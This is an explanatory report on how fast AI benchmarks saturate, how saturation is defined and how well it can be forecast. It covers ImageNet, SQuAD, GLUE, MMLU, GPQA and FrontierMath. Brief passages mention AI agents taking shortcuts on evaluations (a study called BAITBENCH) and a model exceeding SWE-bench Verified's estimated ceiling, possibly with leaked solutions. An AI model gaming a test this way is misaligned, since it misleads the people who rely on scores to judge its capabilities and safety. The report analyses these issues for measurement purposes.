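# How fast AI benchmarks saturate under optimization pressure, and how well this can be forecast

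## What saturation and optimization pressure mean

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. ImageNet, a collection of labeled photographs, was the standard benchmark for image recognition in the 2010s. Later benchmarks consist of exam questions, research mathematics problems, or bugs in real software that a system has to fix. Developers report benchmark scores when they release a model, and safety teams use some of the same tests to decide whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

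A benchmark is useful only while its scores separate better systems from worse ones. It is saturated once the best systems all score near the top of the scale and the differences between them are no larger than measurement noise. Some benchmarks take far longer than others to saturate. ImageNet supported model improvements for nearly a decade, according to *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems. On SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks from 2019, systems reached roughly the human level in about a year. How well a benchmark's lifetime can be forecast matters to anyone who needs a working test at a particular moment, such as when a new and possibly dangerous model arrives.

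### The parts of a benchmark

MMLU illustrates these parts. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) describes 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, which students collected from free online sources such as practice papers for the US medical licensing examination. The test set contains 14,079 of them. The scoring rule is accuracy, the share of questions on which the system picks the option in the answer key.

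Each MMLU question has four options, so guessing earns 25% on average, which is the chance-level floor. Three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, scored between 24.9% and 26.0%, so the benchmark did not distinguish them. A benchmark can be uninformative at the bottom of its scale as well as at the top. The largest version scored 43.9%. Tests that ask for free-form answers usually have a floor close to zero.

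A human baseline gives the scale a reference point, but it depends heavily on who takes the test. Hendrycks and colleagues found that workers recruited online, without special training, answered 34.5% of MMLU questions correctly. They estimated expert accuracy at 89.8% by combining 95th-percentile scores from the real exams with educated guesses for subjects that had no such data.

The ceiling is the highest score a perfect system could get. It is often below 100% because some answer keys are wrong. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema, Leang and colleagues, 2024) had experts check 100 questions in each subject and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test contains errors. A perfect system would be marked wrong on many of those questions, which puts the ceiling somewhere around 94%. Virology was much worse, with errors in 57 of the 100 questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 60% on the full virology sample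 and 91% on the questions without errors. Errors also change how systems rank. One version of Meta's Llama 3.1 ranked 16th on all the virology questions and first on those without errors.

Builders seldom know a benchmark's ceiling when they release it. FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI first estimated that about 5% of the problems were faulty, based on second reviews of a random subsample. The June 2026 revision, documented in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, addressed errors in 42% of the problems.

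Faulty graders lower the ceiling in the same way. SWE-bench Verified uses automatic tests to grade 500 software repair tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. Reviewers found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), typically tests that reject correct repairs. Those 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no system can pass them without inside knowledge, and the unaudited tasks are sound, the ceiling is about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

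### The standard error of a score

A score is an estimate, and its precision depends mostly on the number of questions. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. What one wants to know is the share of the whole pool that the system would answer correctly. If it answers a share s of n questions correctly, the standard error, which is the typical distance between the observed score and that wider share, is

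√(s(1 − s)/n)

and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score.

If a model scores 90% on a benchmark with 200 questions, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1/200) = 0.021, or 2.1 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 86% to 94%. With 10,000 questions, fifty times as many, the standard error is only about seven times smaller, at 0.3 points, and the interval runs from 89.4% to 90.6%.

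The difference between two systems' scores is noisier than either score alone, because both scores contain error. Its standard error is √(SE_A² + SE_B²), where SE_A and SE_B are the standard errors of the two scores. For two systems near 90%, a lead must reach 5.9 points on 200 questions, or 0.8 points on 10,000, to be significant at the usual 95% level. An analyst who has the results for each question can detect smaller leads, because two systems tend to fail on the same questions and part of the noise cancels. With a correlation of 0.5 between their answers, the lead required on 200 questions falls to 4.2 points.

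The formula can also understate the uncertainty in a benchmark score. Questions that share a source provide less information than the same number of independent questions. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the true standard error was three times what the formula gives. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) also advises against using the formula on tests with fewer than a few hundred questions, so the 200-question example is at the edge of its reliable range. For example, if a system solved all 43 problems in FrontierMath's hardest tier, the formula would wrongly give a standard error of zero.

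### Three rules for calling a benchmark saturated

People may declare a benchmark saturated under any of three rules. Under the human-baseline rule, a benchmark is saturated when the best system has passed a stated human score. Under the ceiling rule, it is saturated when the best score is close to the ceiling, which often means reaching a fixed threshold such as 90%. Under the separability rule, it is saturated when the leading systems' scores are within measurement noise of one another.

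Writers often mix different meanings of "saturation". Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023) cites both ImageNet, where the best accuracy, 91%, had risen only 0.1 points in a year, and a test of questions about images, where the best system scored 84.3% against a human baseline of about 80%. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) uses "above 90%" as the criterion in one place and a vanishing spread among models of the same period in another.

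The choice matters, as shown by an invented score history for a benchmark with 1,000 questions, a human baseline of 80% and a ceiling of 95%. The last column of the table, calculated with the formula above, gives the lead that the best system would need over the fifth-best for the difference to exceed noise.

| Months since release | Best score | Fifth-best score | Actual lead (points) | Lead needed (points) |
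|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 33% | 12 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | 11 | 4.3 |
| 12 | 82% | 70% | 12 | 3.7 |
| 18 | 91% | 84% | 7 | 2.9 |
| 24 | 93% | 89% | 4 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 94% | 92.5% | 1.5 | 2.2 |

This benchmark saturates at month 12 under the human-baseline rule, month 18 under a 90% threshold, and month 30 under the separability rule. Changing only the number of questions can move the separability date. If the same systems had earned the same percentages on 200 questions, the lead needed at month 24 would have been 5.6 points. The actual lead was 4, so the benchmark would have saturated six months sooner. With 10,000 questions, the top five would still be separable at month 30.

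None of these rules is reliable on its own. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, above the online workers' 34.5%, so MMLU was saturated by that baseline on the day it appeared, even though GPT-3 was less than halfway to the expert baseline. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) rejects human baselines as a criterion because systems can still differ from one another after passing humans. A 90% threshold fails wherever the ceiling is below 90%, as it probably is on SWE-bench Verified. Separability fails when the leading systems bunch together at a low score because the test is too hard for all of them. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation, and note that a new kind of model may spread the scores out again. Their definition of saturation therefore requires the top systems to be both indistinguishable and close to the ceiling, though the graded saturation index they compute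 from the five best scores mostly captures the bunching.

In this report, "saturation" on its own has that double meaning. A benchmark's useful life is the time from its public release to its saturation under a stated rule, and the sections below give the rule for every useful life they report. The two lifetimes at the start use different rules. SuperGLUE's year runs until scores reached the human baseline, while ImageNet's decade runs until scores stopped improving.

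Systems with equal scores may still differ in ability. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this by showing an AI judge only correct solutions to questions that leading older models had all answered correctly. The judge compared newer models with older ones in pairs. Its predictions of the newer models' ability on harder questions had about a fifth of the squared error of a baseline based only on the saturated scores. The method was less reliable in other periods. Judges from late 2024 underrated the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

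### Five channels of optimization pressure

Optimization pressure is all the effort that raises scores on a benchmark, whether or not anyone aims it at that benchmark. It acts through five channels.

General improvement raises a model's ability on many tasks at once, and comes from more computing power, more data and better training methods. GPT-3's score on MMLU rose from chance to 43.9% as the model's size grew. This looks like general improvement, since OpenAI had built the model before the benchmark appeared.

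Elicitation is the use of prompts, tools, computing time and repeated attempts to get the best performance from a finished model. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3-mini scored 11% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's run, while OpenAI's announcement included a figure of at least 25%. In a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, Epoch AI suggests that heavy computing, tools or majority voting might explain the gap.

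Training on the type of task means adding training material that resembles the test, such as thousands of other multiple-choice exam questions, but not the test itself. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) do not consider this malpractice, but *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* shows that it distorts comparisons, because one model family can look better than another merely because it had more of this training.

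Test-set reuse is the practice of choosing among many models or settings by their scores on the same test questions. The highest score is partly due to luck. For example, if 20 settings each have a true score of 90% on a 200-question test and their errors are independent, the best of their measured scores will be about 4 points too high on average. This excess is smaller the more the settings fail on the same questions.

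Contamination occurs when a model's training data includes test questions, their answers or close copies. OpenAI found that all the frontier models it probed could reproduce the original fix or the exact problem wording for some SWE-bench Verified tasks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, distinguishes leakage through the data from repeated querying of the same held-out questions, which leaks information through the evaluator. A developer can therefore overfit to a test even if none of its questions are in the training data.

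Only general improvement is progress in the ability that the test is meant to measure. A score on MMLU's 14,079 questions, for example, is a proxy for academic knowledge and reasoning in general. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes two steps, from the measurement to the thing measured and from there to what people care about, and either can fail. Contamination and test-set reuse break the first step, because they raise the score on these questions but would not raise it on new questions of the same kind. Training on the type of task mostly weakens the second, because the system may have become better at four-option exam questions while its wider knowledge has grown much less. Elicitation leaves the model unchanged and brings out more of what it could already do.

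Training on the type of task a test uses is the debatable case. If a test asks for software repairs and a developer trains on other software repairs, some of the gain will be useful to programmers. The Max Planck essay compares this to judging a weaker student who has crammed against a stronger one who has not. The remedy is to give each model the same task-specific training before comparing them. *Train-Before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang et al., 2026) found that after this training, a single underlying factor accounts for nearly all the differences in scores across models and tests. This is good evidence that a general component exists and that raw scores obscure it.

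All five channels count equally in dating saturation. A benchmark may saturate because systems have mastered the ability it is meant to measure or because developers have become good at the test, and the score history alone can't show which. Lewis points out that a flattening curve doesn't show that AI progress is slowing, since scores have to flatten as they approach 100%.

### The forecasting question

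A forecaster tries to predict when a benchmark will saturate under a named rule, using its design and early scores. The design includes the number and type of tasks, the floor, an estimate of the ceiling, the range of difficulty and who can see the questions. A complete forecast gives a date and a range that shows how large the error is likely to be. Forecasters can later check how many months the date was off, and whether their 80% ranges contained the true date 80% of the time. Most statistical attempts use a capability score, a single number that places models and benchmarks on one scale.

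Forecasting saturation is harder than extending a curve, for several reasons. If a benchmark's highest achievable score is unknown, the score at which it saturates is also unknown. Benchmarks that have not yet saturated give only a lower limit on their useful life, and leaving them out of an average makes lifetimes look too short. Builders also choose tasks with current and near-future models in mind, as Lewis observes, so a benchmark's lifetime partly reflects how far ahead its builders aimed. Targeted effort may also grow once a benchmark becomes prominent, in which case its first months are a poor guide to later optimization pressure.

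How much forecast error a benchmark's owners can tolerate depends on lead time, the time from deciding to build a benchmark to getting its first usable results. According to *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation*, writing and checking tasks is so slow and expensive that it is hard to update benchmarks fast enough to keep up with frontier models. If a replacement takes nine months to build and the current test will last twelve, the owners have three months to notice that they need a replacement and start building it. A forecast that is off by six months can leave them without a working test.

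## Benchmark histories: image and language tests, 2009 to 2021

Between 2015 and 2021, AI systems passed the human baseline on five prominent benchmarks, one for image recognition and four for language. This took between less than ten months and about five years from each benchmark's release. In all five cases, the date depends on which humans the benchmark's builders measured and how they measured them.

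### ImageNet and its yearly competition

Researchers published the ImageNet photo database in 2009 and started a yearly competition based on it in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) describes the rules. Participants trained their systems on about 1.2 million photographs, each labeled with one of 1,000 categories. The systems then labeled 100,000 test photographs, whose correct labels the organizers kept secret. The main score was top-5 error, the share of images for which none of a system's five guesses matched the label. Allowing five guesses partly compensated for photographs that showed several objects but had only one label.

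Russakovsky and colleagues report the winning scores up to 2014. *Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge (ILSVRC) 2017* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2017) gives the later scores and the number of entries.

| Year | Winning top-5 error | Entries, all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 28.2% | 35 |
| 2011 | 25.8% | 15 |
| 2012 | 16.4% | 29 |
| 2013 | 11.7% | 81 |
| 2014 | 6.7% | 123 |
| 2015 | 3.6% | 157 |
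| 2016 | 3.0% | 172 |
| 2017 | 2.3% | 115 |

The trend broke in 2012, when a University of Toronto team won with a deep convolutional neural network, a kind of model that learns visual features directly from pixels. The runner-up, using older methods, had an error of 26.2%. Extending the trend from 2010 to 2011 would have put error at 5% around 2020, but it reached that level in 2015. The 2012 result also drew in competitors. In 2013, 24 teams took part, most of them using convolutional networks, compared with 21 teams in the previous three years combined.

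The human baseline for ImageNet comes mainly from one person. Russakovsky and colleagues had two annotators learn the categories and then label test images. The first practiced on 500 images, then labeled 1,500 with a top-5 error of 5.1%. The second practiced on 100, then labeled 258 with an error of 12.0%, often because this annotator overlooked the correct category among the thousand. GoogLeNet, the 2014 winner, had an error of 6.8% on the first annotator's images. The researchers predicted that humans would soon need significant effort, expertise and time to beat the best systems.

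Five months later, in February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* reported an error of 4.94%, which it described as the first published result to surpass humans on this task. It added that the result did not show machine vision to be better than human vision in general. The margin was also well within sampling error, since the human figure was based on 1,500 images and has a 95% confidence interval of about 4.0% to 6.2% by the standard-error formula. The winner of the 2015 competition had an error of 3.6%, which is below that range.

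The date when systems passed human performance depends on which person they are compared with. Systems beat the second annotator's 12.0% error rate in 2013. Both annotators were wrong on only 2.4% of the 204 images they both labeled, and no winning system had an error rate below that until 2017. Those images were somewhat easier than average, however.

Competition at the top also led to the best-known case of test-set reuse. ImageNet's test server allowed each team two submissions a week. The organizers (2015) found that a team from the Chinese company Baidu had used at least 30 accounts to submit at least 200 times between November 2014 and May 2015, when the limit allowed about 47. They declared the results not comparable with others and asked the team not to submit again for 12 months. Submitting so often could have improved the team's best score by chance. If 200 systems all had a true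 error of 5% and their scores varied independently by chance, the best would look about 0.2 percentage points better than it was, which is slightly more than the margin by which *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* had passed the human baseline.

The organizers held the last competition in 2017 and marked its end with a workshop, ImageNet's *Beyond ILSVRC* (2017). The top four entries had errors of 2.25%, 2.48%, 2.74% and 2.96%. Each entry trailed the one above it by more than 0.15 points, a gap larger than the noise on a test of 100,000 images. The top-5 test could still rank the leaders, so by the separability rule it had not saturated when the competition ended, more than two years after the first system passed the human baseline.

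### How much of ImageNet's remaining error lay in the labels

Researchers kept using ImageNet after 2017. They mostly reported top-1 accuracy, which allows one guess per image, on a separate set of 50,000 validation images with public labels. By 2020 the best models scored about 88%. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues, 2020) examined whether the remaining 12 points were due to errors by the models or errors in the labels.

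The researchers collected a new set of labels in three steps. First, six varied models proposed labels for every image. On a sample that experts had labeled, these proposals covered 97% of the correct labels. Second, the researchers kept the original label wherever all the models agreed with it, which left 24,889 images for people to check. Five raters per image judged whether each proposed label applied. Third, a statistical model combined the ratings, giving less weight to raters who seemed to make more errors. This produced 57,553 labels for 46,837 images. The researchers dropped the other 3,163 images because no label survived. Under the new scheme, a model is right if its single guess matches any of the accepted labels.

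The original ImageNet labels scored 90.0% against the new ones, and two models had already scored higher, at just above 90.5%. Gains on the original labels had also become a weaker sign of gains on the new ones. Each extra point of accuracy on the original labels corresponded to 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 among the stronger half.

One reason is that models had learned cues about which of several correct labels the original labeling process had assigned, and that skill is of little use elsewhere. More than three quarters of the photographs labeled "desktop computer", for example, also show a monitor, a keyboard and a desk. A model that picked one of the valid labels at random would match the original label about 30% of the time, but the best models matched it 71% of the time. Even so, researchers who collected new test images found that gains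 on the old images carried over to the new ones.

Estimates of how much of the measured error came from faulty labels vary with the method. The top single model's error fell from 11.6% on the old labels to 9.5% on the new ones, which suggests that labels accounted for about a fifth of it. But the new labels had faults too, and non-expert raters often could not tell similar animal species apart. *When does dough become a bagel?* (2022), an expert review of the mistakes that remained in top models, found that nearly half were not mistakes. The labels' share of the error probably grows as models improve, because the models make fewer real errors while the labels stay the same.

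A later and larger correction raises doubts about the ceiling. Trained annotators relabeled all 50,000 validation images for *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2026), which found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong and that 3.8% of the images contained no object from any of the 1,000 categories. On the remaining 48,114 images, a system that was always right could match the original labels at most 91.4% of the time. EVA-02, a strong image model, matches them 91.3% of the time but gets 8.6% of those images wrong by the new labels.

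The model can only score that high by repeating some of the original labeling errors. The published figures imply that it gives the original label on at least 1,300 of the 4,150 images where the new annotators rejected that label. Some of those rejections may be mistakes, since the annotators were not wildlife experts. But ImageNet's training labels came from the same process as its test labels, so a model can learn to repeat the errors. A score near the ceiling therefore does not show that a system labels images as accurately as a perfect system would.

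Top-1 accuracy with the 2012 labels remains the most commonly reported number in visual recognition, according to Volkov and colleagues, even after the stall at 91% that Stanford HAI reported.

### SQuAD 1.1 and 2.0

In June 2016, *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) introduced a reading test of 107,785 questions about passages from 536 Wikipedia articles. The system answers each question by picking out a stretch of text from the passage. The test scores answers by exact match and by F1, which gives partial credit for words that overlap with a reference answer. The paper's own model scored 51.0% F1. Within four months, another group had reached 70.3% on the slightly revised version 1.1.

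To get a human baseline, the builders had several crowdworkers answer the same questions and measured how well their answers agreed, which gave 86.8% F1. This figure partly reflects highlighting habits, because two people who both understand a passage may still highlight slightly different words. Stanford's leaderboard for the benchmark lists higher human scores of 91.2% F1 and 82.3% exact match for version 1.1.

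The date when systems passed human performance depends on which of these figures is used. A system from Google and Carnegie Mellon University had passed the human exact-match score by March 6, 2018. Its F1 of 89.0% was above the original paper's human figure but below the leaderboard's. Microsoft Research Asia passed the leaderboard's human F1 on September 26, 2018, 27 months after the benchmark's release. Scores kept rising for almost three more years, to 95.7% F1 in July 2021.

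SQuAD 2.0, Stanford's harder successor to the original SQuAD, added more than 50,000 questions that look answerable but are not, and a system must decline to answer them. The leaderboard's strongest entry from May 30, 2018 had an F1 of 66.3%, against a human score of 89.5%. Less than ten months later, on March 20, 2019, a joint team from the Harbin Institute of Technology and iFLYTEK passed the human score by 0.02 points, a margin far too small to distinguish from noise. The best score reached 93.2% in June 2021.

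Systems reached the human level on SQuAD 2.0 in roughly three stages. By mid-September 2018, systems designed for this kind of question had reached 77.1%. In early November, Google's BERT scored 83.1%. BERT was a general language model that Google had trained first on large amounts of ordinary text and then on the benchmark's questions. Over the next four months, teams gained the last six points by adding components to BERT and combining several copies of it.

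### GLUE and SuperGLUE

GLUE appeared in April 2018. It averages scores on nine language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The best early system scored about 70. GLUE's creators considered solving it "beyond the capability of current transfer learning methods" (quoted in Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021, *Dynabench*). In transfer learning, a model learns from general text before it trains on a specific task. BERT used this approach and scored 80.5 in October 2018.

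GLUE had no overall human baseline when it came out. Researchers measured one about a year later by briefly training crowdworkers and taking the majority answer of five on a sample of each task. This baseline was 87.1, and systems passed it in June 2019, 14 months after GLUE's release. By December the best score was 90.1.

GLUE's builders had already released SuperGLUE in May 2019. They kept the two GLUE tasks on which machines still did worst and asked other researchers to propose new ones. They chose tasks that most college-educated English speakers could do but BERT could not do well, and included longer passages and more varied question formats. The human baseline, 89.8, again came largely from crowdworkers.

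This selection gave SuperGLUE about as much room for improvement as GLUE had at its start. SuperGLUE's best initial system scored 71.5, 18 points below the human baseline, while GLUE's started about 17 points below. Google's T5 model reached 88.9 by October 2019, which meant systems had closed 95% of the gap in the first six months. Microsoft's DeBERTa passed the baseline more than a year later, in January 2021, with 90.3. SuperGLUE therefore lasted about half a year if saturation means coming close to the human baseline, and 20 months if it means exceeding it.

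### The chart of benchmarks reaching human level

Kiela and colleagues drew a widely copied chart of such histories. Its six curves cover ImageNet, both versions of SQuAD, GLUE, and two tests from the 1990s, one for recognizing handwritten digits and one for transcribing telephone speech. The older curves take many years to reach the human level, while the newer ones rise almost vertically. They write that a milestone that used to take decades now takes just a few years.

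The vertical axis does not show raw scores. Contextual AI, a company where some of the chart's creators later worked, gave the formula in a 2023 update:

rescaled score = (X − H) / |B − H|

Here X is a system's score, H is the human baseline and B is the best score in the benchmark's original paper. Every curve therefore starts at −1 and crosses zero when a system matches the human baseline. On SQuAD 1.1, the early score of 70.3% becomes (70.3 − 91.2)/40.2, or −0.52.

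Rescaling hides how many points systems had to gain on each benchmark, although it does not change the date on which a curve crosses zero. The climb from −1 to 0 was about 40 points on SQuAD 1.1 and 23 on SQuAD 2.0. Systems gained about 1.5 points a month on the first and 2.4 on the second. At the slower pace, they would still have reached the human level on SQuAD 2.0 in about 16 months, compared with 27 on SQuAD 1.1. By this rough estimate, the smaller starting gap explains around two thirds of the difference in time, and faster progress explains the other third. Points on the two tests are not strictly equivalent, so the split is only an illustration.

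The choice of benchmarks also biases the chart toward its message. A benchmark from 2018 had only three years to reach the human level before the chart was drawn in 2021, while one from 1998 had more than two decades. Recent benchmarks with slow progress would appear as unfinished curves if they were included. Kiela and colleagues mention one, a test that annotators had written specifically to fool language models, on which GPT-3 scored barely above chance. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (2022), a survey of 3,765 benchmarks, found other patterns, including long stagnation followed by a burst of progress.

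The dates for the five benchmarks in this section support a weaker claim.

| Benchmark | Release | First score | Human baseline | First passed | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (top-5 error) | 2010 | 28.2% | 5.1% | February 2015 | about 5 years |
| SQuAD 1.1 (F1) | June 2016 | 51.0% | 91.2% | September 2018 | 27 months |
| GLUE | April 2018 | about 70 | 87.1 | June 2019 | 14 months |
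| SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | by May 2018 | 66.3% | 89.5% | March 2019 | 10 months |
| SuperGLUE | May 2019 | 71.5 | 89.8 | January 2021 | 20 months |

The language tests saturated faster than ImageNet, but the newest of them lasted longer than the two before it, so there was no steady acceleration. If saturation means reaching the human baseline, SuperGLUE did not saturate faster than GLUE, contrary to Contextual AI's update.

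The human baseline is also only one of the three rules for saturation. ImageNet's winning error more than halved after February 2015, and SQuAD 1.1 scores rose 4 points after September 2018, so both tests remained useful for comparing systems well after the chart would count them as finished. Passing the baseline also didn't mean that systems could read as well as people. Kiela and colleagues point out that adding one relevant sentence to a passage could fool question-answering models. They proposed replacing fixed tests with rounds of new questions that people write to defeat the current best model.

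### Optimization through public leaderboards

In this period, the optimization pressure came from research groups at universities and companies that competed for places on public leaderboards. More than fifty institutions entered the ImageNet competition in its first five years. The SQuAD leaderboard includes entries from Google, Microsoft, Alibaba, an insurance company and many anonymous teams. Most of their work was aimed directly at the benchmarks. ImageNet and SQuAD provided large training sets made in the same way as the test questions, and the rules invited participants to use them. Training on the type of task being tested was the normal way to take part, though today it complicates comparisons between general models.

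A single score history does not show how much of the gain came from this targeted work and how much from general improvement. BERT was a general advance, but the teams that took it past the human score on SQuAD 2.0 spent four months tuning it for that test. The number of entries does not show the effect of targeted work either. ImageNet entries rose from 29 in 2012 to 172 in 2016 while error fell from 16.4% to 3.0%. More competitors may have sped up progress, but the success of 2012 also attracted them.

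A single benchmark's history can't show how long it would have lasted under less pressure or with harder tasks, because each benchmark reaches a given baseline only once. Comparing several benchmarks adds less information than their number suggests, because the same advance can saturate more than one. BERT and its direct successors saturated SQuAD 2.0, GLUE and SuperGLUE within two years of one another, so these three histories are closer to one observation of a sudden advance than to three independent measurements of how long a language benchmark lasts.

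## Benchmark histories: exams, mathematics and agent tests, 2020 to 2026

For ImageNet and SQuAD, teams had trained a separate system on each benchmark's own examples. After 2020, developers mostly built one general model and ran it on many tests. MMLU, a set of exam questions, was among the first of these tests. MATH, from 2021, consists of problems from school mathematics competitions, and HumanEval consists of short Python exercises. GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam contain questions that specialists wrote to be hard even for other specialists. FrontierMath ranges from undergraduate problems in Tier 1 to research problems in Tier 4. In SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, a system carries out a task, such as repairing a program or editing a spreadsheet, and software checks the result. The ARC-AGI tests are visual puzzles in which a system works out a rule from a few examples.

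Each date below is the release month of the first general model or agent known to have passed 50% or 90%. The systems differed in their tools and number of attempts, so a stricter rule would move some dates by months.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Release | Best score at release | Passed 50% | Passed 90% | Recent best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 100 | Nov 2019 | about 20% (2020) | late 2024 | Dec 2025 | 98.5% |
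| MMLU | 14,079 | Sep 2020 | 43.9% | Dec 2021 | Dec 2023 | about 93% |
| MATH | 5,000 | Mar 2021 | 6.9% | Jun 2022 | Sep 2024 | 97% (2025) |
| HumanEval | 164 | Jul 2021 | 28.8% | Mar 2023 | May 2024 | 94% (2024) |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | Nov 2023 | 39% | Mar 2024 | Nov 2025 | 96.0% |
| OSWorld | 369 | Apr 2024 | 12.2% | by Jul 2025 | by Aug 2026 | 90.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | Aug 2024 | 33% | late 2024 | Apr 2026 | 95.0% |
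| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 295 | Nov 2024 | under 2% | Mar 2026 | by Sep 2026 | above 90% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | Jan 2025 | 13.4% | by Jun 2026 | not yet | 65.0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 120 | Mar 2025 | under 5% | Dec 2025 | by Jul 2026 | 95.0% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 43 | Jul 2025 | 6.3% | Mar–Jun 2026 | Sep 2026 | 100% |

Digital Applied (2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified in June 2026. The model failed 25 of the 500 tasks, so it must have passed at least 57 of the 82 in which OpenAI's reviewers had found serious flaws. Its score is above the estimated ceiling of 84%, which assumed that no system could pass the flawed tasks without inside information. Either many of those tasks were passable without such information, or the model had it. OpenAI had already dropped the benchmark, partly because solutions had leaked.

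Humanity's Last Exam is the only test in the table on which scores can still rise a lot. The leading score in April 2026 was 44.7%, according to *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026). By September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1, but that model had tools, which probably account for some of the difference.

### MMLU's rise and plateau

MMLU scores rose by 42.5 points in the first 30 months, from GPT-3's 43.9% to GPT-4's 86.4% in March 2023, and by about 4 points in the next 25 months. Lee gives 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025, and notes that AI companies have since stopped reporting MMLU scores.

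Google had already announced a score of 90.0% for Gemini Ultra in December 2023, by sampling 32 answers to each question. The date when models first reached 90% on MMLU, just above the estimated expert level of 89.8%, therefore depends on how much elicitation one allows.

Lee estimates that faulty questions limit the highest honest MMLU score to about 93%. Frontier models have all scored between 88% and 93% since 2024, and Lee suggests that the differences between them could be random noise. Sampling noise is too small to explain the whole spread. With 14,079 questions, a lead of about 0.7 points is significant by the standard-error formula, and a 5-point gap would be significant even if the true error were three times larger, as Miller found on DROP. Prompts and answer formats may well explain some of the spread. MMLU has enough questions but too little room below the ceiling, and the nearer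 a model gets to that ceiling, the more its rank depends on how it happens to answer the questions whose answer keys are wrong.

### GPQA Diamond, 2023 to 2025

GPQA Diamond has 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Greg Burnham, who leads benchmarking at Epoch AI, describes its construction as unusually expensive. Several experts reviewed each question, and experts also tried one another's questions, which showed, for example, that physicists found the chemistry questions very hard. Experts answer about 65% of the questions in their own field correctly and 34% of those in other fields, compared with 25% for random guessing.

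GPT-4 scored about 39% on GPQA Diamond when the test appeared in November 2023. CodeSOTA's *GPQA* records 59.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 78% for o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released three months later. That jump of nearly 19 points was about as large as the gain over the previous seven months. It raised the best score above the specialists' 65%, so GPQA Diamond lasted ten months by the human-baseline rule.

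GPQA remained informative for more than a year after that. Burnham points out that o1 completely saturated some mathematics tests on arrival, while GPQA still had questions that the new models could not answer. No model scored above 90% until Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, two years after the benchmark's release, and Burnham dates saturation to that winter.

The separability rule gives a similar date. In April 2026 the six best models on CodeSOTA's list all scored between 89.9% and 91.9%, but on 198 questions a lead at that level has to reach 5.6 points to exceed noise. By September 2026 the top three were within one point of each other, a gap of one or two questions, according to *GPQA Diamond* by the testing company Vals AI. The company had by then stopped running the test on new models.

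Test settings sometimes affected scores more than the choice of model did. Anthropic reported 65% for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI ran the same model 16 times, got an average of 55%, and attributed the gap to prompts and other settings. The model matched the specialists in Anthropic's test but not in Epoch AI's.

The expert checking seems to have given GPQA Diamond a high ceiling. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.0%, which would be very unlikely if many of the answer keys were wrong. The benchmark could therefore measure progress over almost the whole range from guessing to a perfect score, unlike MMLU.

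### FrontierMath Tier 4 and the audit

FrontierMath also had expert authors and peer review, but its answer keys turned out to be much worse. Epoch AI released Tiers 1–3 in November 2024 because older mathematics tests no longer separated the leading models, and added Tier 4 in July 2025. Most Tier 4 problem writers were professors or postdoctoral researchers. Each spent several weeks on a small research project and condensed the result into one problem with a computer-checkable answer, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*, an article by henry (2026) for the Chinese outlet QbitAI.

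Tier 4 began with 50 problems, two of them public, so scores are out of the other 48. The best model in July 2025 was OpenAI's o4-mini, which solved three problems, or 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*). GPT-5 Pro solved six in October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 18, or 38%, in March 2026.

OpenAI then noticed more errors than it had expected, and Epoch AI began an audit. It used two AI models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, to find suspect problems, which mathematicians then reviewed. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI warned in a notice on *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the models had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that most of the flags were probably right. It released the corrected version on June 12.

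| | Problems before | Corrected | Removed | Problems after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |

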